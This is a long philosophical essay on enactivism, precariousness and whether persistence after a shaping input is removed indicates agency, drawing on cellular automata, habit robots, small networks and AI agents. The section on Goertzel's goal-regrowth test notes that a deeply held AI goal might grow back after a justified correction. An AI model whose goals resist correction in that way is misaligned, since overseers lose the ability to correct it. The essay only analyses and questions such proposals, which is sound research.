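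Enactivists disagree about how special precariousness is. *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016) explains it more loosely, as the possibility of death, finds it in hurricanes and sand dunes, and treats life as an extreme case of something common. A dune fits the stricter definition only while the wind blows, stripping sand from one side while the dune's shape makes sand settle on the other. In still air, the dune stays as it is without this process. *Pregnant Agencies* argues that organisms are precarious mainly because they have to keep producing themselves, which requires exchange with their surroundings, while also keeping themselves distinct from those surroundings. Too much exchange or too much separation would destroy them. Decay is secondary in this account, since all systems far from equilibrium tend to decay.

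### A glider in the Game of Life

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three kinds of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. These terms seem to refer to the whole system, its individual processes, and its dependence on a flow of energy. They argue that each kind of fragility depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge from its operation. Only the emergent aspects can disintegrate without maintenance. They illustrate this, and how the three kinds relate, with a pattern called a *glider*.

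The glider lives in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. All squares update together. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. Every other square is off at the next step. Here is a glider (# means on) and what it becomes one step later:

```
. # .         . . .
. . #         # . #
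# # #    →    . # #
. . .         . # .
```

At each step two of the glider's five squares go off and two others come on. After four steps the original shape reappears one square further along the diagonal. The grid and the rule are hardwired, so nothing that happens on the grid can damage them. The glider is emergent, since gliders are not part of the rule, and it exists only as long as the squares keep switching in the right order.

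In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul use the glider to calculate the limit of a system's viability. Most models stipulate this limit, for example by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen level. Beer and colleagues argue that the limit can come from the system itself only if the system is *systemically precarious*, which requires its identity to emerge from some underlying material into which it can decay.

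Their derivation begins with processes. In each process, the rule turns one square on or off, or keeps it on or off, depending on the state of that square and its neighbours. Each result helps to set off further processes at the next step. Allowing for everything the glider might meet at its edge, they find 352 processes and 5,912 links of dependence. Of these processes, 32 depend on others but support none, so they fall outside the closed network. They correspond to waste that the glider sheds as it moves.

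Overlapping processes must match on the squares they share, so they fit together like pieces of a jigsaw. This yields sixteen arrangements, which are the glider's two forms in four orientations, each with a mirror image. Beer and colleagues work out which surroundings turn one of these arrangements into another and group those surroundings into six classes. A glider can survive these disturbances, but all others destroy it.

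They consider a region of 78 squares, enough for a glider and the two layers around it, which has 2⁷⁸ possible states. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of these states have a glider at the center, but the glider lasts to the next step in only about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ of them. If every state with a glider were equally likely, the glider would survive a single step about once in 790 tries. On an otherwise empty grid, it lasts forever. So the glider as a whole does not decay by itself, although each of its live squares would turn off at the next step without the others, and most collisions destroy it.

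Damage to the glider itself is just as serious, since switching off any one of its five squares leaves no glider. Switching off the right-hand square in the row of three on the left above makes everything vanish within three steps. Switching off the left-hand square of that row produces a *block*, a two-by-two arrangement of squares that never changes.

The block is a problem for the definition. It seems as inert as a rock, yet each of its four squares stays on only because the other three are on, and would go off in one step without them. If one square goes off, the remaining three turn it on again, a kind of self-repair that the glider lacks. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, constructs the same kind of dependency network and viability limit for the block as for the glider. So a pattern can have closure and precarious parts without doing anything that resembles action.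 Requiring thermodynamic fragility would exclude the block, since the Game of Life applies its rule without using energy and the block doesn't have to obtain anything to continue, but it would exclude the glider for the same reason.

A growing neural cellular automaton, in which a learned rule replaces Conway's, offers a partial analogue of self-maintenance. It grows a shape and repairs it after damage. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* reports that the finished shape keeps undergoing small updates, and that suppressing them impairs its recovery from damage. This is evidence that upkeep and repair share a mechanism. It is weaker evidence of precariousness, because a shape that recovers poorly from damage would not necessarily run down if left undamaged.

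### From precariousness to normativity

Enactivists want more from precariousness than a description of how cells persist. They use it to explain *normativity*, the property of having standards by which an activity succeeds or fails for the system itself. Stripped down, the argument goes:

1. The system can cease to exist.
2. Its own activity affects whether it does.
3. Therefore some outcomes are good or bad for it.

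The first premise requires a fact about when the system has ceased to exist. There is such a fact for the glider, but it depends partly on how the observer defines destruction. Beer and colleagues count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization, and they acknowledge that the limits of its viability would move if they counted a glider that re-forms immediately afterwards as having survived. The observer's definition does not affect what the squares do.

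The second premise excludes the rock, but without precariousness it would include too much. Aluminium exposed to air forms a thin layer of oxide that shields the metal underneath, and the layer grows back if scratched. The metal's reaction with air therefore affects how long the metal lasts. A scratch may be bad for the owner, but nobody infers that it is bad for the aluminium. The aluminium is not precarious, because it lasts when the reaction has nearly stopped, whereas a cell lasts because its reactions continue.

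Even with that repair, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises establish only that certain events help the system to continue. Calling those events good for the system also requires the premise that continuing is good for it, and a causal contribution to survival does not establish that. Maturana himself drew no such conclusion and treated purpose as part of an observer's description. *Living systems* compares his autopoietic approach with the enactive one on whether living things warrant the language of purpose and valuation when other natural phenomena usually do not.

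The enactivist can reply that the objection assumes a system that already exists and then needs an interest in survival added to it. This is true of an engine, which is still an engine when it fails to run, so someone outside it has to want it to run. An organism exists only as the activity of maintaining itself, and when that activity fails, nothing remains that could be indifferent to the failure. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* also applies the terms "means" and "ends" to the parts of a closed living system, where each process is a means of producing the others and an end that the others produce.

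This reply answers part of the objection. If it is right, the system's organization determines what counts as failure, and an observer who preferred a different standard would be describing something else. But it doesn't show that failure matters to the system. A glider also exists only as an ongoing activity, its squares also support one another, and most collisions would destroy it. Either those collisions are bad for the glider in a sense so weak that little follows from it, or the argument needs another premise.

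Many enactivists accept that closure and decay are not enough for agency. *Pregnant Agencies* treats adaptivity, the capacity to register that viability is running out and respond, as a necessary step from mere physical and chemical interaction to a perspective on the world. Nave instead thinks that closure among precarious processes misses the mutual dependence between a body's structure and its activity, which she uses closure of constraints to capture. In her view, only a system with closure of constraints has its own existence as the goal of its operations. Her proposal would exclude the Game of Life glider if its squares do not count as constraints, but one could still ask why a goal in this sense should be a value.

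The argument also ties every norm to survival, but salmon die after spawning, and cells in a developing hand destroy themselves so that the fingers can separate. Defenders can attribute the norm to the lineage or the whole body instead, but then the system whose existence is at stake is not the one that acts.

### Dormancy

A tardigrade is an animal about half a millimetre long that lives in moss and other damp places. When its surroundings dry out, it can lose nearly all its water and almost stop its metabolism. It can remain in this state for years and become active again when wetted. Many bacteria form spores that last even longer. In both cases, activity has almost ceased but the parts do not promptly decay, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that an organism exists only as the activity of maintaining itself. A dried tardigrade can resume its activity once what is missing is restored,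 as Nave's control centre can, although this was supposed to be a difference between them.

One response is to deny that the dried animal is alive. That would be consistent with *Re-evaluating boundary conditions of the concept of life*, which associates life with processes of change rather than a state of being. But then life can stop and start again in the same body, which undermines the enactivist's reply to the objection about value, because something does remain when the activity fails.

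Another response is that a spore does decay, but slowly, as unrepaired damage to its DNA builds up. In the equation above, drying reduces d without bringing it to zero. This is true, but copper wire also corrodes slowly. If slow decay is enough for the spore, it seems to be enough for the wire too.

Defenders can also point out that the organism prepared for dormancy. A bacterium builds the spore's coat, and some tardigrades make protective proteins as they dry, whereas the control centre did not make its own wires. This difference is real, but it concerns what produced the parts, not whether they decay, so the defence depends on closure over a whole life cycle.

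The best answer seems to be restricting the claim to active organisms. Nave's contrast still holds in that form, since a tardigrade that is wet and warm but no longer metabolizing will rot, while a control centre that loses power in the middle of a working day will not. The restriction matters little for agency, because a dried tardigrade does nothing that we would need an agent to explain. It matters more for normativity. Crushing a dried tardigrade seems as bad for it as crushing an active one, and if so, what is good or bad for an organism cannot depend only on what it is currently doing to stay in existence. A defender would have to say that crushing a dried tardigrade is bad because it prevents the active life the animal could have resumed.

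### What information is worth to survival

Precariousness concerns what would happen if a system's activity stopped. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) ask instead how much a system's continued existence depends on the correlation between its state and that of its surroundings. They propose a measure of this dependence that applies to any physical system.

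They start from entropy, which is low when a system is almost certainly in one of a few states and high when it could be in any of very many. Their measure of viability at a time τ is negative entropy,

V = −S = Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at that time. The reasoning is that there are vastly more ways of being dead than alive. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. A system whose state could be almost anything is therefore almost certainly not in a viable one. Roughly, if N states are possible and A of them are viable, then

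probability of being viable ≤ (log N − S) / (log N − log A).

If a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which 2²⁰ are viable, and an entropy of 60 bits, it has at most about an even chance of being viable. Low entropy does not guarantee viability, because a system can be reliably in the wrong state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also note that entropy does not track identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy.

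They measure the *value of information* by comparing two futures. In one, the system and its environment start with their actual correlations. In the other, an intervention scrambles those correlations at the start, so that each state of the system occurs as often as before but is independent of the environment's state. Both futures then run forward to time τ. The value of information is how much lower the system's viability is at τ in the scrambled future.

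Their examples are thought experiments. Swapping rocks between fields would make them no more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air would be about as likely to persist for an hour. The value of information is therefore very low in both cases. It is high for birds that remember where they hid food, because they would fare much worse after a year in randomly chosen forests. Hurricanes and birds both need a constant flow of energy, so that need does not distinguish them, but this measure does. However, it groups hurricanes with rocks, even though only hurricanes are far from equilibrium.

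Kolchinsky and Wolpert also calculate the measure for a simulated food-seeker. Food is equally likely to be at any of five locations in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and moves towards it. It eats when it is within one location of the food, and dies if it goes five steps without eating. Its knowledge of the food's location amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits. But the agent can reach food at any of the three central locations immediately, so it gains nothing by telling those apart. Only about 1.37 bits affect its survival, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert call these *semantic information*.

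Scrambling the information sends the agent towards a random location, and it sometimes starves. After five steps, the loss of viability averages about 22.1 bits, about 9.5 times the 2.32 bits of information the agent started with. In a second version, the agent moves away from where it believes the food to be. Its information now harms it, and the same measure gives about −13.7 bits. The measure therefore allows for something like being misled, which many philosophers require of any account of meaning.

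The size of these numbers depends heavily on how the model stipulates death, as a single state with 100 bits of internal entropy. A higher entropy would make the same information more valuable. In Beer and Di Paolo's terms, this death is hardwired. Nothing in the simulated agent decays or gets replaced, so an agent can score high without being precarious.

A high value of information does not always require activity either. If salt crystals in a desert and quartz pebbles in a stream were swapped at random, much of the salt would dissolve within a day. The original pairing of mineral and place therefore had a high value of information, even though neither mineral used it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version of the measure avoids this result because it scrambles only information that the system picks up along the way, and the crystals pick up none. A bacterium does pick up such information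 when it senses a food gradient.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a physical system has, the more it is an autonomous agent, and that one might find agents by searching for the boundaries and timescales that maximize this information. They leave open which version of the measure is best. For now, the scientist also has to choose the viability function, so the measure does not show that survival is a standard for the system itself. They think it may be possible in principle to derive that function from the attractors of the system and its environment.

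## What persistence after release shows

The release test looks simpler to apply than an analysis of closure or Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, since an experimenter only has to withdraw the shaping input and watch what happens. The argument that the result bears on agency has three steps:

1. If a pattern outlasts its shaping input, its cause now lies in the system.
2. A system that causes its own continuation is self-determining.
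3. Self-determination is a mark of agency.

On this view, persistence after release is evidence of agency, though not proof. It is good evidence only if agents persist much more often than other things do. Suppose 90 percent of agents passed some version of the test, and 80 percent of everything else did too. A pass would then multiply the odds that something is an agent by 90/80, or about 1.1, which would barely justify running an experiment.

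### Slow decay

Persistence after release does not establish an inner cause, because the structure may only be fading slowly. Suppose a structure has no self-drive, so nothing maintains it after release, and it decays as e^(−t/τ), where τ is its time constant. If τ is 100 seconds, about 95 percent of the structure remains after 5 seconds, and an observer with a slightly noisy instrument would probably report that it persists. About 37 percent remains after 100 seconds and 5 percent after 300.

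Waiting longer solves the problem if the experimenter has some idea of τ. Otherwise it is better to reduce the structure's level and see whether it recovers. If the experimenter halves the level of both a slowly fading structure and a self-sustaining one, the fading one will be at 47.6 percent of its original level five seconds later, while the self-sustaining one should be recovering. A large enough reduction pushes even a self-sustaining structure out of its basin of attraction, so the experimenter should try several sizes and give little weight to a failure to recover from the largest.

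Recovery after a push rules out slow decay, but it doesn't show that any activity is maintaining the pattern, because a ball that has settled in the far hollow of its bowl also rolls back. To test whether an activity maintains a pattern, the experimenter has to block that activity and change as little else as possible, as the copper spiral did by drawing heat from the candle flame.

| | Lasts long after release | Recovers from a small knock | Fades when its activity is blocked |
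|---|---|---|---|
| Ringing bell | No | No | Fades anyway |
| Ball in the far hollow | Yes | Yes | No, since it has no activity to block |
| Electronic latch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The latch is an obvious objection to the argument, because it passes everything in the table and nobody thinks it is an agent. A defender can reply that the test correctly places the cause of the latch's persistence inside it. This reply supports the first step of the argument but undermines the conclusion, because something other than an inner cause must then separate agents from latches.

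### A robot with a habit

Habits are a natural place to look for patterns that last because they keep happening. Egbert and Barandiaran modelled habits with a simulated robot in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (2014). They compare the robot's controller to a field of grass, where walkers wear down a path and the path attracts more walkers.

The controller stores a large number of *nodes*. Each node records what the robot's sensors and motors read at some moment and how those readings were changing. When the robot returns to similar readings, the nearby nodes push its motors to change as they did before, and also pull it towards readings it has met before. Each node has a weight w that follows

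dw/dt = −1 + 10·d,

where d is 1 when the robot's current readings match the node exactly and falls almost to 0 a short distance away. On a scale where each sensor and motor runs from 0 to 1, a node gains weight only while the robot's readings are within about 0.05 of it. The rest of the time it loses weight. By the model's formula for influence, a new node that the robot never revisits drops to half its original influence after about 440 units of time.

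In the simplest experiment, the robot moves along a line past a light. For 20 time units, a training program drives it back and forth on one side of the light. When the program stops, the controller takes over, and the robot keeps oscillating at about the same frequency, amplitude and distance from the light. At time 35, the experimenters move it back to its starting place, and it soon resumes the oscillation.

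This looks like persistence with recovery, but the test is too short to show that the habit maintains itself. In the 15 time units between the release and the move, even a node that the robot never revisited would have lost only about 2 percent of its influence. The move also displaced the robot without changing the nodes. So the experiment shows that the stored nodes make the oscillation an attractor, but not that the oscillation preserves the nodes.

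In a longer experiment, robots with two wheels and two light sensors learned to approach a light directly, to approach it while wiggling from side to side, or to avoid it. Training lasted 100 time units, and every 50 units the experimenters moved each robot to a random position. After release, the robots kept behaving much as they had learned to, for longer than the nodes last without reinforcement. Egbert and Barandiaran call this their first clear example of a self-maintaining habit. The behaviour takes the robot back through the same sensor readings, and this restores the nodes that produce the behaviour.

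They also say that a habit vanishes if something prevents the robot from performing it, and they compare this to Bénard cells disappearing when the heat is turned off. They argue for this from the equations and do not report a run that tests it. The claim is less certain than it sounds, because the motors follow a weighted average of the nearby nodes, which hardly changes if all the nodes along a path fade together. A neglected habit might therefore survive until the robot did something else in the same region and added newer, heavier nodes. Fading does make this easier, since the controller adds nodes only where the existing ones have become sparse or weak, but in that case disuse alone would not destroy the habit. Holding the robot still for a few thousand time units and then releasing it would test this directly.

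These patterns can form without training. In a third experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran filled the controller with 5,000 nodes from random walks and started the robot many times from random positions. It settled into a handful of repeated movements, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In one, the robot traced a rounded square around the light. They also saw habits that did not last, such as a tight loop that crept towards the light until the robot reached sensor readings at which other nodes controlled its movement.

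Some trained behaviour cannot survive release in this model. Suppose the training program made the robot oscillate widely for ten seconds and narrowly for the next ten. The controller could not reproduce the switch, because nothing in the robot's readings marks when it should happen. A pattern can therefore fail the release test because the system cannot keep track of it, even if the system can sustain other patterns.

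The habit also lies partly outside the robot. It involves the nodes, the robot's body and the light, and the robot would form different habits if the light moved or disappeared. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* compares simulated robots with different senses and finds that habits are more alike among robots with the same sense than between robots with different senses. "Its cause now lies in the system" is true here only if the system includes part of the robot's surroundings.

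### A network that registers its own actions

Two preprints from 2026 apply something like the release test to small artificial neural networks. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, trained a network of fewer than 100,000 parameters to predict a fluctuating signal. The network carries an internal state from each step to the next. In the causal version, this state determines an action that changes one channel of the signal two steps later. In the control version, random noise with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation replaces the action, so the network's state no longer affects the signal.

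The action switches on and off in bursts. An extra training signal pushed both versions to encode whether they were acting, and a classifier could read this from the internal state with 95.3 percent accuracy in the causal version and 91.9 percent in the control. Ye then removed the extra signal and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps with all parameters frozen. Accuracy was still 94.9 percent in the causal version but fell to 53.9 percent in the control, close to guessing.

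Ye concludes that a network sustains a representation of itself only when that representation helps it to predict. The experiment seems to support less than this, because usefulness for prediction can change a network only through learning, and the freeze had stopped all learning. Usefulness therefore cannot have maintained anything during the 5,000 steps, and no weights could have decayed either. The control may have collapsed because its earlier accuracy depended on constant readjustment, which the freeze ended.

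The causal version has a simpler advantage. Its action depends on its internal state and soon shows up in its input, which gives it fresh evidence of whether it is acting. Ye acknowledges that this encoding stays anchored in the current observation. Persistence is weaker without that anchor. When Ye tested a network's encoding of having *recently* acted, accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent after the extra signal ended. In the main result, a loop through the outside world probably keeps refreshing the network's reading of whether it is acting. That is relevant to closure, but it is different from a stored self-image that preserves itself.

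The contrast between 94.9 and 53.9 percent also appears to come from a single run, since Ye reports several random seeds only for a comparison of ways to choose actions. Recovery from disturbance did not depend on action. An earlier version of the network, which predicted the signal but could not affect it, returned to its attractor after Ye injected noise into its state, with a recovery score of 95 percent.

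### Behaviour that survives the loss of memory

In *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, Han (2026) follows up by asking whether a system's ability to tell which events it caused changes what it does after it has lost its record of those events.

Han's main experiment uses simulated spiking neurons. The agent chooses between actions, one of which is immediately comfortable but causes damage after a delay. It has an episodic memory of recent experiences and a slow store made up of the neurons' learned output weights. What Han calls an agency gate controls whether the slow store learns about damage. The agent compares how well its model of the action it took predicts the outcome with how well its models of other actions do. If the model of the action it took predicts much better, this suggests that the action was responsible, and the gate allows the slow store to update.

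After the agent had learned, Han cleared its episodic memory and let its neurons' activity die down. The table shows how often the agent chose the safe action, averaged over 50 runs of each condition.

| Condition | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| Episodic memory kept | 0.96 |
| Episodic memory cleared | 0.92 |
| Cleared, and slow weights reset | 0.00 |
| Cleared, after learning without the agency gate | 0.00 |
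| Cleared, after learning with the record of who acted shuffled | 0.00 |

Resetting the slow weights is a good control because it shows that the surviving behaviour depended on those weights and not on leftover activity in the neurons. But the experiment gives no evidence that the behaviour renews the weights, or that the weights would fade without it, so it shows only that the weights store what was learned.

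In the shuffled condition, the agent apparently learned that the safe action was the risky one, and this mistake survived the clearing of memory as well as the correct lesson did after normal learning. Its risk estimates for the two actions differed by as much as they did after normal learning, but in the opposite direction. A release test that measured only persistence would give both agents the same result.

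Han also compared two agents that were about equally good at detecting their own influence, with scores of 0.825 and 0.828, but only one could write to the slow store. Both avoided the damage while they had their episodic memory. After Han cleared it, the agent that could write to the slow store always chose safely over 40 runs, and the other never did. This result is close to inevitable given the design, because the second agent had nowhere else to keep the lesson, but it illustrates that detecting one's own influence need not change one's later behaviour. In a harder task, with 24-dimensional observations and a different harmful action in each of six situations, the rates of safe choice were 0.74 and 0.00 respectively, compared with 0.20 for random choice.

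Another of Han's experiments comes closer to testing a disturbance. An agent learned eight tasks in turn, while misleading events that it had not caused pointed to wrong answers on the earlier ones. With the agency gate and no episodic memory, its final accuracy was 0.88, because the gate kept the misleading events out of the slow store. This resistance to damage is useful, but it doesn't show whether a lesson would recover after being damaged.

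Both preprints describe minimal models, and both say so. Han has promised to release the code and data when a journal publishes the paper.

### Whether an inner cause is enough

Even if an experiment avoids all these problems and shows that the cause of a pattern lies inside the system, the argument still depends on the claim that a system with such a cause determines itself. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) reject this claim in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*. They accept that a system driven entirely from outside is not autonomous, but say that neither is one driven from inside, because a system controlled by one of its parts is still under control. They add that a system that ignores its surroundings altogether only endures, and that if enduring were enough, mountains would count as alive.

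Di Paolo and Iizuka built a simulated agent to illustrate the problem. It moved left and right under falling shapes, and an external signal controlled which shape it should catch. It was supposed to catch circles and avoid diamonds when the signal was 0, and do the reverse when the signal was 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85 percent of the time. They then replaced the external signal with a small oscillating circuit connected to the agent's sensors. When a shape came into view, the circuit settled at a high or low value, depending on where it was in its cycle. Following this internal signal, the agent caught some circles and avoided others for no apparent reason.

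But the circuit could just as well have sent its signal by remote control from another room. Moving it inside the agent changed where the instructions came from, but not how the agent was organized. Similarly, a release test could show that a latch wired into a robot keeps it turning left, but nobody would conclude that the robot had decided to turn left.

Di Paolo and Iizuka favor a second model, in which an agent develops a preference for one of two lights. The agent's neural connections stay fixed while its neural activity is within either of two ranges, one for each light. When the activity is outside both ranges, the connections change until the activity returns to one of them. Over 100 presentations of the two lights, the agent approached light B for about the first 25, light A for about the next 35, and then light B again.

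To find out how committed the agent was at different times, the experimenters restarted it from the same internal state with the lights in many positions. At some points in the sequence it went to light B from practically every arrangement, while at others its choice depended on where the lights were. Its behaviour always had both internal and external causes, so there was no point in asking which was responsible, but the surroundings could alter its course more easily at some times than at others. Di Paolo and Iizuka think that movement between committed and open periods is closer to autonomy than either period alone, although they do not claim that this agent is autonomous. They chose its two ranges in advance, and most of its parts are not precarious.

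Their discussion also suggests that persistence can count against agency. Ordinary purposeful behaviour ends when it succeeds or when the agent gives up. Behaviour that does not end may be a compulsion, as when a moth keeps circling a candle. A night watchman who continues his rounds for years after the warehouse has closed does not seem to be more of an agent than one who goes home, yet only the first passes a release test on the rounds.

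A defender of the test might answer that it should apply to the watchman and not to his rounds. When he goes home, he is still alive and doing things, so something has outlasted the job. This is reasonable, but if the pattern in question is the continued existence of the whole organism, the test becomes a test for self-maintenance in general, and the earlier difficulty about flames comes back.

### Deleting a goal

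In July 2026, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested a test of this kind for AI systems in *Goals That Grow Back*. The test deletes the explicit statement of a system's goal and checks whether the goal returns. Goertzel distinguishes three ways of having a goal. A goal is *stored* if a sentence somewhere in the system expresses it. It is *stable* if the system limits its deliberate changes to itself so that they do not lead away from the goal. It is *possessed* if the system's ordinary processes would restore both its wording and its influence on behaviour after a deletion. He thinks a person's honesty is possessed in this sense because it is spread across habits, memories and relationships.

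To make this precise, Goertzel imagines a dial that shows how far a system is from holding its goal securely. Zero means that the goal is intact and in control of behaviour. Possession then requires two things:

- *Recovery*: the system's normal operation tends to turn the dial back down.
- *Limited damage*: an injury turns the dial up only in proportion to its size, so no small injury can have an enormous effect.

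The expected recovery time can serve as the dial. If a system needs an average of ten more hours to regrow its goal, the dial reads ten, and the reading falls by an average of one for each hour of normal operation.

The recovery condition is the knock-down test applied to goals. It extends Goertzel's earlier framework, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), from changes that a system chooses to changes that happen to it, such as forgetting or corruption. It also offers a simple explanation of gradual drift. If each round of changes and damage adds 3 to the dial, and repair between rounds can remove up to 4, a dial that starts at zero never goes above 3. If repair can remove only 2, the reading after each round is one higher than the last and eventually passes any limit, even though no round looks worse than another.

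Goertzel wants to run copies of a system in a sandbox, damage them in different ways and plot recovery time against the amount of damage. This would measure the goal's *regenerative depth*, which is how much damage, and of which kinds, it can undergo and still return. Researchers could then use measurements from some kinds of damage to predict recovery from others, which would make the idea testable. His post reports no such measurements, but he writes that the experiments "will be done soon", starting with one on a single agent. He says that agents built with his group's OmegaClaw software can possess goals and that his OpenClaw agents do so to a much lesser degree, but he infers this from how they use their memory, not from a deletion experiment.

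A pass would also need careful interpretation, because a web server that restores deleted settings files from a backup does so promptly and takes proportionately longer when more files are missing. Goertzel's planned system has explicit repair rules, such as one that rederives a missing goal from surviving memories. The designer would have written that rule, much as the designer of the shape-catching agent supplied the circuit that gave the instructions. Goertzel could say that the rule differs from a backup because it rebuilds the goal from many scattered traces, any of which might be missing. That would make the goal harder to destroy, but the rule that restores it would still come from the designer.

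A reader of the post also objected that the dial registers any movement away from the current goal, whether the cause is damage or a justified correction, so a deeply possessed goal might grow back after a correction just as it would after damage. Goertzel does not want goals to be permanent, and he includes a checkpoint that vets deliberate changes. However, the checkpoint as he describes it compares the size of a change with the system's capacity for repair and does not assess whether the change is good.

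Some evidence suggests that an agent's behaviour can differ from its written self-description. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built on a language model had its original self-description restored after a change, but its behaviour still followed the changed pattern. The experiment altered only text and memory, without retraining the model. It used one family of models and a few hand-made tasks, and the paper treats the result as preliminary. The result suggests that editing or deleting a sentence may not remove everything that shapes an agent's behaviour, so a goal might return after deletion only because the deletion was incomplete.

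It also matters what the experimenter withdraws. Goertzel says that a goal given to a language model in a prompt is external to it, and so is the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a score. But after training with a reward ends, the network continues to behave as it learned to, because its weights no longer change. Any trained network therefore passes a release test that withdraws only its training signal.

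### Leaving a system alone

Selzer (2026), in *When Does a Machine Become a Self-Conscious Agent?*, proposes a test that withdraws more. The *Silence Test* removes external prompts and reinforcement to see whether the system continues to direct its own activity and revise itself in light of its history. It is meant to detect self-conscious agency, which is narrower than agency. Selzer lists five requirements for self-conscious agency: inquiry the system starts itself, a lasting and revisable model of itself, values it generates internally, limited reflection on its own thinking, and influence in both directions between the system and its surroundings.

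A test that requires self-revision is harder to pass than one that requires only persistence. A latch would fail because it stays as it was. The control circuit in the shape-catching agent would also fail because it never changes in response to past events.

The main difficulty is interpreting a language model's inactivity when its input stops. The model produces text only in response to input, so its inactivity may show that it has no self-directed activity, or only that the experimenter has removed something it needs to run, as removing oxygen puts out a flame. Experimenters usually get around this with a program that feeds the model its own output and tells it to continue. The activity then goes on, but it is debatable whether the program only supplies what the model needs to run or keeps prompting it.

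In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave language-model agents a lasting memory and fed their output back to them, but set them no task. Across 18 runs with six models, some agents carried out long projects, some investigated their own thinking, and some theorized about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every run.

Conversations between models can also settle into a pattern. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations in which two copies of the model had no set task. Nearly all of them turned to consciousness or the nature of the models' existence, and many went on to gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Models also reached it within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated evaluations that gave them specific tasks or roles.

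The word "attractor" fits, and the conversation partly re-creates its own conditions, since each spiritual message makes another more likely. But the models' weights did not change during the conversations, and training had already fixed how the models would tend to reply. A stricter test would interrupt an established pattern with messages on unrelated subjects and measure how often, and how fast, the conversation returned to it. Even a quick return would be little evidence of whether the models had any stake in the conversation.

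### Outside support

Someone who can walk only with a stick, or remember appointments only with a diary, is still an agent. If an experimenter took these aids away, the person would stop walking or keeping appointments. So failing a release test does not show that a system lacks agency, just as passing one does not show that it has agency.

One reply is that sticks and diaries are part of the supply, which the test is supposed to leave in place. This reply requires a way to separate supply from shaping input that doesn't depend on the desired result. One possible criterion is that a shaping input affects *which* pattern occurs, while a supply affects only whether it continues. By this criterion, wax and oxygen are supply for a flame, and a prompt that sets a task is shaping input. But a diary determines which appointments its owner keeps, and the robot's light helps determine which habits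 it forms. In such cases the support is both supply and shaping input, and the best an experimenter can do is report exactly what was removed.

### Stored patterns and stakes

The remaining objection is that repeating a stored pattern doesn't make the behaviour good or bad for the agent. Han's agent avoids damage because of the values of certain weights, and it would keep doing so even if avoiding damage no longer helped it.

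Enactivists would answer that a habit is different because it depends on its own repetition. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* describes a habit as both precarious and self-maintaining, and *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* reports the enactive view that habits generate norms that do not come from metabolism. People prefer what is habitual and comfortable, and acting on that preference preserves the habit.

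This describes something a music box lacks, but it is not obvious whose norm it would be. If Egbert and Barandiaran's robot stopped circling the light, it would lose the habit but be no worse off. A person may be better off without a habit, such as smoking. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for agency or whether agency requires a set of habits that regulate one another.

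### What a controlled result supports

A pattern may last for many times its decay time after release and recover from disturbances of several sizes. If it also fades when the experimenter blocks one particular activity, but survives when a comparison intervention does similar damage elsewhere, the experimenter can claim that this activity maintains the pattern without help from the shaping input. The claim could be wrong, but an engineer could use it, for example, to decide which part of an AI system to change to remove an unwanted behaviour.

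The experiments described above support claims about where the cause of the lasting behaviour lies, with different degrees of confidence. In Han's model, the cause lies in the slow output weights, and the reset shows this fairly directly. In the habit model, it probably lies in a loop through the nodes, the robot's movements and the light, although nobody has reported the experiment that would break the loop. In Ye's network, it seems to lie in the connection between the network's actions and its later input. Anyone inferring agency from these claims would have to explain why a cause in that place makes the system an agent when a cause inside a latch does not.

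## Stability that is not agency

The latch passed the release test because it returns to its state after a small disturbance. Marbles, flames and people do much the same, so passing the test does not show that a system is an agent. Philosophers faced this problem in the mid-twentieth century, when they tried to explain goal-directed behaviour without appealing to conscious purposes or future causes.

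### Marbles and kidneys

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel relied on two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour is *persistent* if the system adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from a certain state. (This sense differs from lasting after release.) It is *plastic* if the system can reach that state by different routes or from different starting points. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both marks with the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90 percent water. When an animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

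A marble in a bowl also has both marks. It rolls to the bottom from any side, and it rolls back after a knock. Nagel saw that if we accept that the marble has a goal, the same reasoning would cover almost every process, so calling something goal-directed would no longer distinguish it from other things. Bedau adds that this reasoning would give faulty systems the wrong goals. A thermostat with a jammed switch, for example, would count as aiming at an overheated room.

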